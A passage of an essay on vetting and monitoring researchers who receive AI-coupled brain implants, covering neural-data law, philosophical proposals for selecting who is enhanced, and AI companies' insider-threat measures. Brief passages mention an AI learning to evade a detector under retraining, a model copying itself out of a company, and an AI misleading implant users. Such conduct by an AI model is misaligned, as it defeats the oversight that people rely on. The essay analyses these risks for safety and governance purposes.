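Narrower monitoring would avoid many of these difficulties. The company could record only what passes between the recipient and the AI system, including every question, suggestion and command. The recipient would have chosen to send most of this, and outsiders could read it without guessing what a brain signal meant. An outside doctor could receive the health signals and report only whether the recipient was fit for work. The record would miss a plan that the recipient kept from the AI system, but no existing decoder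 could reliably find one either.

### What the law allows

Several governments have begun to protect neural data, meaning information from measurements of the brain or nerves. Most of the new rules concern companies and their customers, so they are hard to apply to employers.

| Rule | Protection | Monitoring as a condition of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's House Bill 24-1058 (2024) | Companies need consent to process neural data that they use to identify people | Does not prevent it, because the state's privacy act excludes employees and job applicants |
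| California's Senate Bill 1223 (2024) | Neural data counts as sensitive personal information, and employees are covered | Probably permits it, if the employer gives notice and collects no more than is reasonably necessary |
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | The law must protect brain activity and information drawn from it | Unsettled, but an employer would face a serious challenge |
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology (2025) | Calls for explicit consent and warns against monitoring workers' productivity or profiling them | Discourages it, but is not binding |

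Chile's amendment had some effect in 2023, when the country's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data. A separate bill that the Senate approved in December 2020 went further. Inglese and Lavazza say it included a right to control the functions of any device connected to one's brain. A recipient with that right could presumably switch the monitor off.

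In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a legitimate reason for collecting data about workers. According to Fast Company Middle East, safety and even productivity can qualify, which leaves employers generally free to monitor workers' brains. The European Union's AI Act has since banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but a company would no doubt describe its monitor as a safety measure.

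Ienca thinks that decoding a person's thoughts should require consent for a specific purpose, and that inferring traits or risks from brain data should also have to be necessary and proportionate, with independent oversight to stop anyone from reusing the data. The limits on inference would matter more to implant recipients, because consent means little when refusing could mean losing the implant.

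In the United States, the bigger obstacle may be an older law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which prohibits most private employers from requiring lie detector tests. The act defines lie detectors to include any similar device used to judge a person's honesty. It would probably rule out using an implant to check whether recipients were lying, but not whether they were falling asleep. It would probably also rule out most of the polygraph screening imagined earlier. The act exempts government employers and lets federal agencies test some defense and intelligence contractors, so an implant program run by the military could require tests that a private AI company could not.

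## Proposals to choose who is enhanced first, and the case against choosing

The first AI-coupled implants will be scarce, so somebody will decide who gets them, even if only by setting a price. Several people who favor or fear enhancing human intelligence have considered whether access to enhancement should depend on character. Most of them have genetic methods in mind, such as selecting or editing embryos, and some of their arguments do not apply to adults who get implants.

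### Yudkowsky and Soares on "pre-aligned" humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to the race toward superintelligent AI, favor enhancing human intelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they argue that the alignment problem is solvable, but that today's researchers, like alchemists who thought they knew how to turn lead into gold, cannot reliably tell a real solution from an attractive mistake. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves.

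Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would be much safer than a superintelligent AI because humans come "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest humans already share basic prosocial motives. They concede that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, but expect the problem to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. The first condition amounts to vetting, and in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people seem to have a chance of telling who is actually kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

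That is a modest claim and probably true, but visible altruism is a weak standard. Robert Hanssen went to mass every day, and Bruce Ivins volunteered for the Red Cross. People would also be more tempted to fake altruism if it were required for great power. Enhancing people slowly is better protection, because others can see what someone does with a little more ability before giving them a lot more. This would suit implants well, because a company could switch on one function at a time.

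AI-coupled implants pose a bigger problem for the "pre-aligned" argument. It depends on the enhanced person still having an ordinary human mind, but the implant would link that mind to the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to align. Someone could accept their whole case for smarter humans and still reject AI-coupled implants as a way to produce them.

### Millidge on people who cannot be rolled back

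The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) thinks aligning enhanced humans looks harder than aligning AI, because humans have selfish drives for power and status, clever sociopaths can plan betrayals and coups, and power tends to corrupt decent people.

Developers can also inspect and change an AI system in ways that nobody can with a person. They know the learning algorithm and data that produced it, and they can read much of its reasoning, pause it, restore an earlier version, run copies under different conditions and edit it directly. They can also copy a well-behaved system, whereas each enhanced person has to turn out well separately. Millidge asks what anyone would do on discovering that a tenth of a group of enhanced people were sociopaths plotting to take over. Execution, permanent imprisonment and "remedial brainwashing" all seem to lead toward dystopia.

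A defender of enhancement can reply that control over a system helps only if someone can tell whether it has turned out right. Millidge admits that developers who keep retraining an AI until a problem disappears may only have taught it to evade their detector. Humans might also start out closer to the desired values. Millidge disputes this, arguing that people get their moral values mainly from culture and language, which language models also learn from. But someone can understand other people's values without caring about them, as a good swindler does.

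Copies of one AI system are safer than a group of enhanced people if a single bad actor is enough to cause a catastrophe, but more dangerous if it would take most of the group. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and so does each enhanced person. If a company runs 200 copies of the AI, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are dangerous, and otherwise none are. With 200 people whose characters are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is dangerous, but on average only two are, and the other 198 could oppose them. Implant recipients who all used the same AI system would carry both risks.

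Much of Millidge's case concerns children not yet born. Geneticists would have to predict their character from genes and then wait about 20 years to see if they were right. An implant candidate, by contrast, is an adult with a record of how they have treated other people. The company could also pause the AI half of the pair or restore an earlier version of it, but it could do neither to the person. Millidge's warning about power also applies to an adult with an implant as much as to anyone else.

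### Moral enhancement as an entry requirement

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would increase the danger from a malicious few. Smarter people would speed up scientific progress, which makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and in a huge population somebody will want to use them. They therefore opposed cognitive enhancement unless it came with extensive moral enhancement, meaning drugs or other biomedical treatments that would make people more altruistic and just. They admitted that effective treatments were probably a long way off.

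The philosopher John Harris objected that delaying cognitive enhancement could lead to more deaths, because smarter scientists might cure diseases that now kill millions. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023) that the delay would also hold back the moral enhancement that is supposed to make cognitive enhancement safe, because moral enhancement needs major scientific advances that smarter scientists would make sooner.

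Gordon and Ragonese propose two stages instead. At first, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancement, and psychologists would screen them for deeply dangerous traits, but not for ordinary flaws. Once moral enhancement was safe and effective, anyone who first volunteered for it could also receive cognitive enhancement.

One of the first researchers might still be malicious. Gordon and Ragonese reply that a small, selected group is very unlikely to include anyone who wants to destroy humanity. As a made-up example, if one person in a million had that wish, about 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion would have it, but a random group of 200 would have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of including one of them.

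This works for people who want to kill everyone, but other people are dangerous too. Gordon and Ragonese set aside lesser failings, such as using greater intelligence for corrupt financial gain, because these do not threaten human survival, but they might in the earlier scenario with twelve implant recipients. A recipient could sell a powerful AI system to a foreign government for money without hating humanity, and far more than one person in a million is greedy.

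Gordon and Ragonese's reply on inequality is weaker. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache warned that an enhanced elite could gain great social power. Gordon and Ragonese think their first stage is less open to this objection because it restricts enhancement to a minority, but a powerful minority is what Bostrom and Roache feared. They would do better to rely on their other argument, that some inequality may be less dangerous than doing nothing.

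### Whether anyone can measure moral character

In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow argues that calling a drug's effects "moral enhancement" assumes a disputed account of what it means to act morally. If a drug counted as a moral enhancer because it made people behave in ways that others like, then alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could sometimes count too.

Vetting has the same difficulty, because a test of moral character also needs a definition of what it measures. Harold Hering's dismissal from missile training showed this problem. A test of altruism would not be enough, since a very altruistic recipient might publish an AI system's files because they sincerely believe the whole world should have them.

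Even if everybody agreed on the standard, it would be hard to test who meets it. The advisers who reviewed tests for pathogen researchers found little evidence that any could identify a future insider threat. A moral treatment would be similarly hard to evaluate, since the outcome that matters is how a person behaves years later, with great power and a strong temptation. A researcher could more easily show that a drug makes volunteers generous with $10 in a laboratory than show how it affects that later behavior.

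If the treatment worked well, requiring it would be an excellent safeguard, because it would improve even people who took it cynically. A treatment that worked only slightly could do harm. People who wanted power would willingly take a pill they expected to have little effect, and others might then trust them more, as colleagues might trust someone who had passed a polygraph.

Screeners can avoid some of this by looking for obvious misconduct instead of measuring goodness. They don't need a theory of morality to reject a candidate who has stalked a colleague or planned to poison someone. Gordon and Ragonese's screening is easiest to defend in this limited form, although it would let through most people who had not yet done anything wrong.

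### The case for open access

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), does not think defenders of HIA should count on choosing good people to enhance. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways that large intelligence gains, perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, might make AI more likely to destroy humanity. Benson-Tilsen does not believe all of them but wants to take the doubts seriously. The essay assumes open access, which rules out the reply that only morally good people would get the technology.

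Benson-Tilsen thinks that restricting access would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Anyone with an effective method would have a strong moral reason to share it, and a group that kept one to itself would cause a lot of justified conflict. The case for open access is strongest for reprogenetics, the practice of influencing the genes of future children. Companies already screen embryos so that parents can reduce their children's risk of disease, and society has a strong interest in making such a technology available to everyone. Assuming open access also makes HIA harder to defend, so a defense that holds under that assumption is more convincing.

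In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that restricting access could itself be dangerous. A minority with bad aims might capture the technology and escape society's control, or the people who had it might become worse over time. Wide access would also strengthen the decent majority who keep others in check.

If this is right, a plan to vet people before enhancing them loses most of its purpose. Suppose a million people want implants and 1 percent are dangerous. A screen as accurate as the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph at its strict setting would still pass about 2,000 dangerous people and turn away about 158,000 safe ones. If even one bad recipient could cause a disaster, the screen would not prevent it. Society would have to depend on the other recipients and on restricting what any one person could do.

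Vetting for particular jobs would still make sense. The Air Force checks the people who hold launch keys, but not everyone intelligent enough to learn to use them. A company could vet whoever holds its passwords or approves the release of an AI system, whether or not that person has an implant.

Even with open access, some people would be enhanced first, and several worries on Benson-Tilsen's list concern them. An early group might become close-knit, share the same mistakes and fail to notice one another's flaws, while the public trusted its members too much. Its members might also be unusually reckless or overconfident, because cautious people would hold back. This seems especially likely when enhancement means brain surgery on a healthy person. The 1,000 candidates in the earlier examples would not be a random sample of researchers, so the base rate of dangerous people could be higher among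 them than among those who never applied.

### Restricting surgery and restricting genes

Benson-Tilsen's claim that restriction is infeasible is less convincing for surgical implants. Each implant needs a neurosurgeon, a hospital, scarce hardware and usually a regulator's approval. An AI-coupled implant also needs continued access to the AI system, which the company providing it could refuse. Doctors already decide who may join current implant trials.

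A company could therefore control access only until a competitor or another government offered a similar implant, or until a software update could turn an approved medical device into an enhancement. Vetting might be possible only between the first operation and general sale. This is roughly compatible with the view of Benson-Tilsen, who does not demand that inventors share a method immediately and expects equal access to reprogenetics only after the expensive early stages.

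The ethical objection to choosing also changes when the enhancement is an implant. Restricting reprogenetics would mean deciding which parents may influence their children's genes, and the children would have no conduct to judge. Refusing an adult an implant for a particular job is more like refusing to certify a missile officer, which most people accept. But if implants became as necessary as literacy, refusing someone an implant would exclude them from much of ordinary life, and the comparison would no longer hold.

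The company has only twelve implants, so it has to choose who gets them. It would favor the rich if it sold them and the reckless if it gave them to whoever asked first. A reasonable compromise would be to reject candidates with serious signs of danger and hold a lottery among the remaining qualified researchers. The company would then have less opportunity to fill the group with loyalists, and nobody would have to rank the candidates by virtue. The best researcher might not be drawn, which is a real drawback if the work is urgent.

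### A few weeks or months

All these proposals assume that enhanced people would remain useful long enough to justify the effort. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post, guessed that humans would control AI for about six more years but would need about 15 to enhance themselves. Shulman (2023) replied in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* that the enhancements on offer would not let people keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI) for more than "a few weeks or months". AI would keep improving while human brains stayed much the same, so a person linked to an AI system would soon contribute very little.

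Shulman thinks enhancement would therefore have to be valuable mainly by improving early decisions, such as decisions about how to align the first AGI. That would require vetting far fewer people, for much less time, than what Yudkowsky and Soares want, which is for many enhanced researchers to work for years or decades after a halt to AI development.

Suppose each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of turning against the project.

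| Program | Person-years of access | Chance that at least one person turns |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people for six months | 6 | about 0.6% |
| 200 people for 20 years | 4,000 | about 98% |

The shorter program could rely much more on initial screening, because people would have little time to develop the debts and grievances that turned most known spies. The longer one would need continuous evaluation, two-person rules and some way to remove people. But a short program is not necessarily safe, since a bad decision about the first AGI might be impossible to reverse.

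A short program would also leave little time for vetting. A Top Secret clearance usually takes several months, which could be longer than the whole period in which a recipient was useful. The company would therefore have to vet a reserve of candidates before it knew whether it needed them. It should also set an end date for the recipients' authority. Otherwise they might still be approving decisions long after the AI system had begun to do nearly all the thinking, and a clean record for the human would then be little evidence that the pair was safe.

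Shulman does see one possible use for brain-computer interfaces, which is to let American and Chinese leaders verify that they are telling the truth about an AGI treaty. Current lie detection is far too unreliable for that.

### How AI companies vet their staff

No company has twelve augmented researchers, but several already have employees who could steal or sabotage a very capable AI system. The most detailed public standard for this risk is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

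Companies that sign the code agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to the parameters of unreleased models. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Signatories also agree to limit how many people have the least protected kind of access, review permissions at least every six months, and train staff to recognize and report insider threats. They agree to use "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check that these measures work, but the code's glossary does not define that term. The code's list of security measures does not specify what a background check should cover or what should disqualify someone.

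In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form voluntary partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum contains no equivalent of the nuclear PRP.

A week later the government used a much cruder screen. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. The article argues for vetting foreign employees by risk, which seems much better.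 Nationality is easy to check, but checking it would not have flagged Hanssen, Snowden or Ivins, who were all Americans.

OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its systems and models. It has also advertised for a personnel security specialist to handle clearances and access to classified government programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, from 2025, describes "information tenting", under which employees can see only the projects they have clearance for. OpenAI also vets some customers through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which gives security experts more capable and less restricted models, with stronger vetting for more powerful capabilities. An implant program could likewise require more checks for each added function.

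Despite these promises, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express, a court filing says he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. Former employees said that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that its recent actions showed that its security program was identifying and responding to risks. The case is undecided, but his alleged use of the AI tool resembles Hanssen's use of the FBI's case system.

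The code's definition of insider threats includes senior management. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic recommended that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Covering leaders is stricter in principle than the nuclear system, which exempts the president from screening. Anthropic has since replaced version 3 of its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

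Most of these measures are meant to stop people from stealing or tampering with models. They resemble the controls on NSA administrators more than the PRP, because they concern access more than a person's continuing fitness. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a forum post, goes further and proposes screening new employees for "dark personality traits" such as deceitfulness and watching them for stress, sudden wealth or odd hours. Sudden wealth is worth investigating, but many people at any AI company are stressed and work odd hours in the month before a release. None of these measures would do much about a trusted researcher who gave bad advice.

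### One insider or two

The twelve recipients would presumably have passed their company's ordinary checks already, so extra vetting needs a further reason. Security specialists have begun to treat AI systems as insiders. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that conventional cybersecurity cannot deal with the risk these systems pose alone and that personnel security experts should help. The European code also counts an AI model that copies itself out of a company as an insider threat. On this view, an AI-coupled implant joins two insiders, the recipient and the AI, and the company has to consider the risk from each of them and from what they do together.

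A researcher at a keyboard could do much of the same harm with the same AI system, but leaves the system behind after work, and the company can end access by closing an account. An implant makes the person and the AI harder to tell apart and harder to disconnect.

How much of this applies depends on whether the implant only reads from the brain or also writes to it. Shulman doubts that faster communication would help much, because the bottleneck is how quickly people think, and a helpful AI could understand ordinary speech. If so, a read-only implant might add little power, and little danger beyond the loss of privacy and the difficulty of removing it. An implant that writes to the brain might improve a person's thinking far more, but Shulman warns against giving an untrusted advanced AI read and write access to human brains. Vetting the wearer may not be enough for this kind of implant.

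Before building a special vetting system, a company could test whether the implant adds any risk beyond that of access to the AI. It could give one group of researchers the implant and a similar group the same AI system on a screen, then have both review AI systems with planted flaws. This would require operating on several healthy people. If the groups performed alike and were equally easy for the AI to mislead, the company should vet people for their access to the AI and ignore who had surgery. If the implant group found more flaws but also accepted more of the AI's false claims, that would be evidence that the implant itself adds risk.
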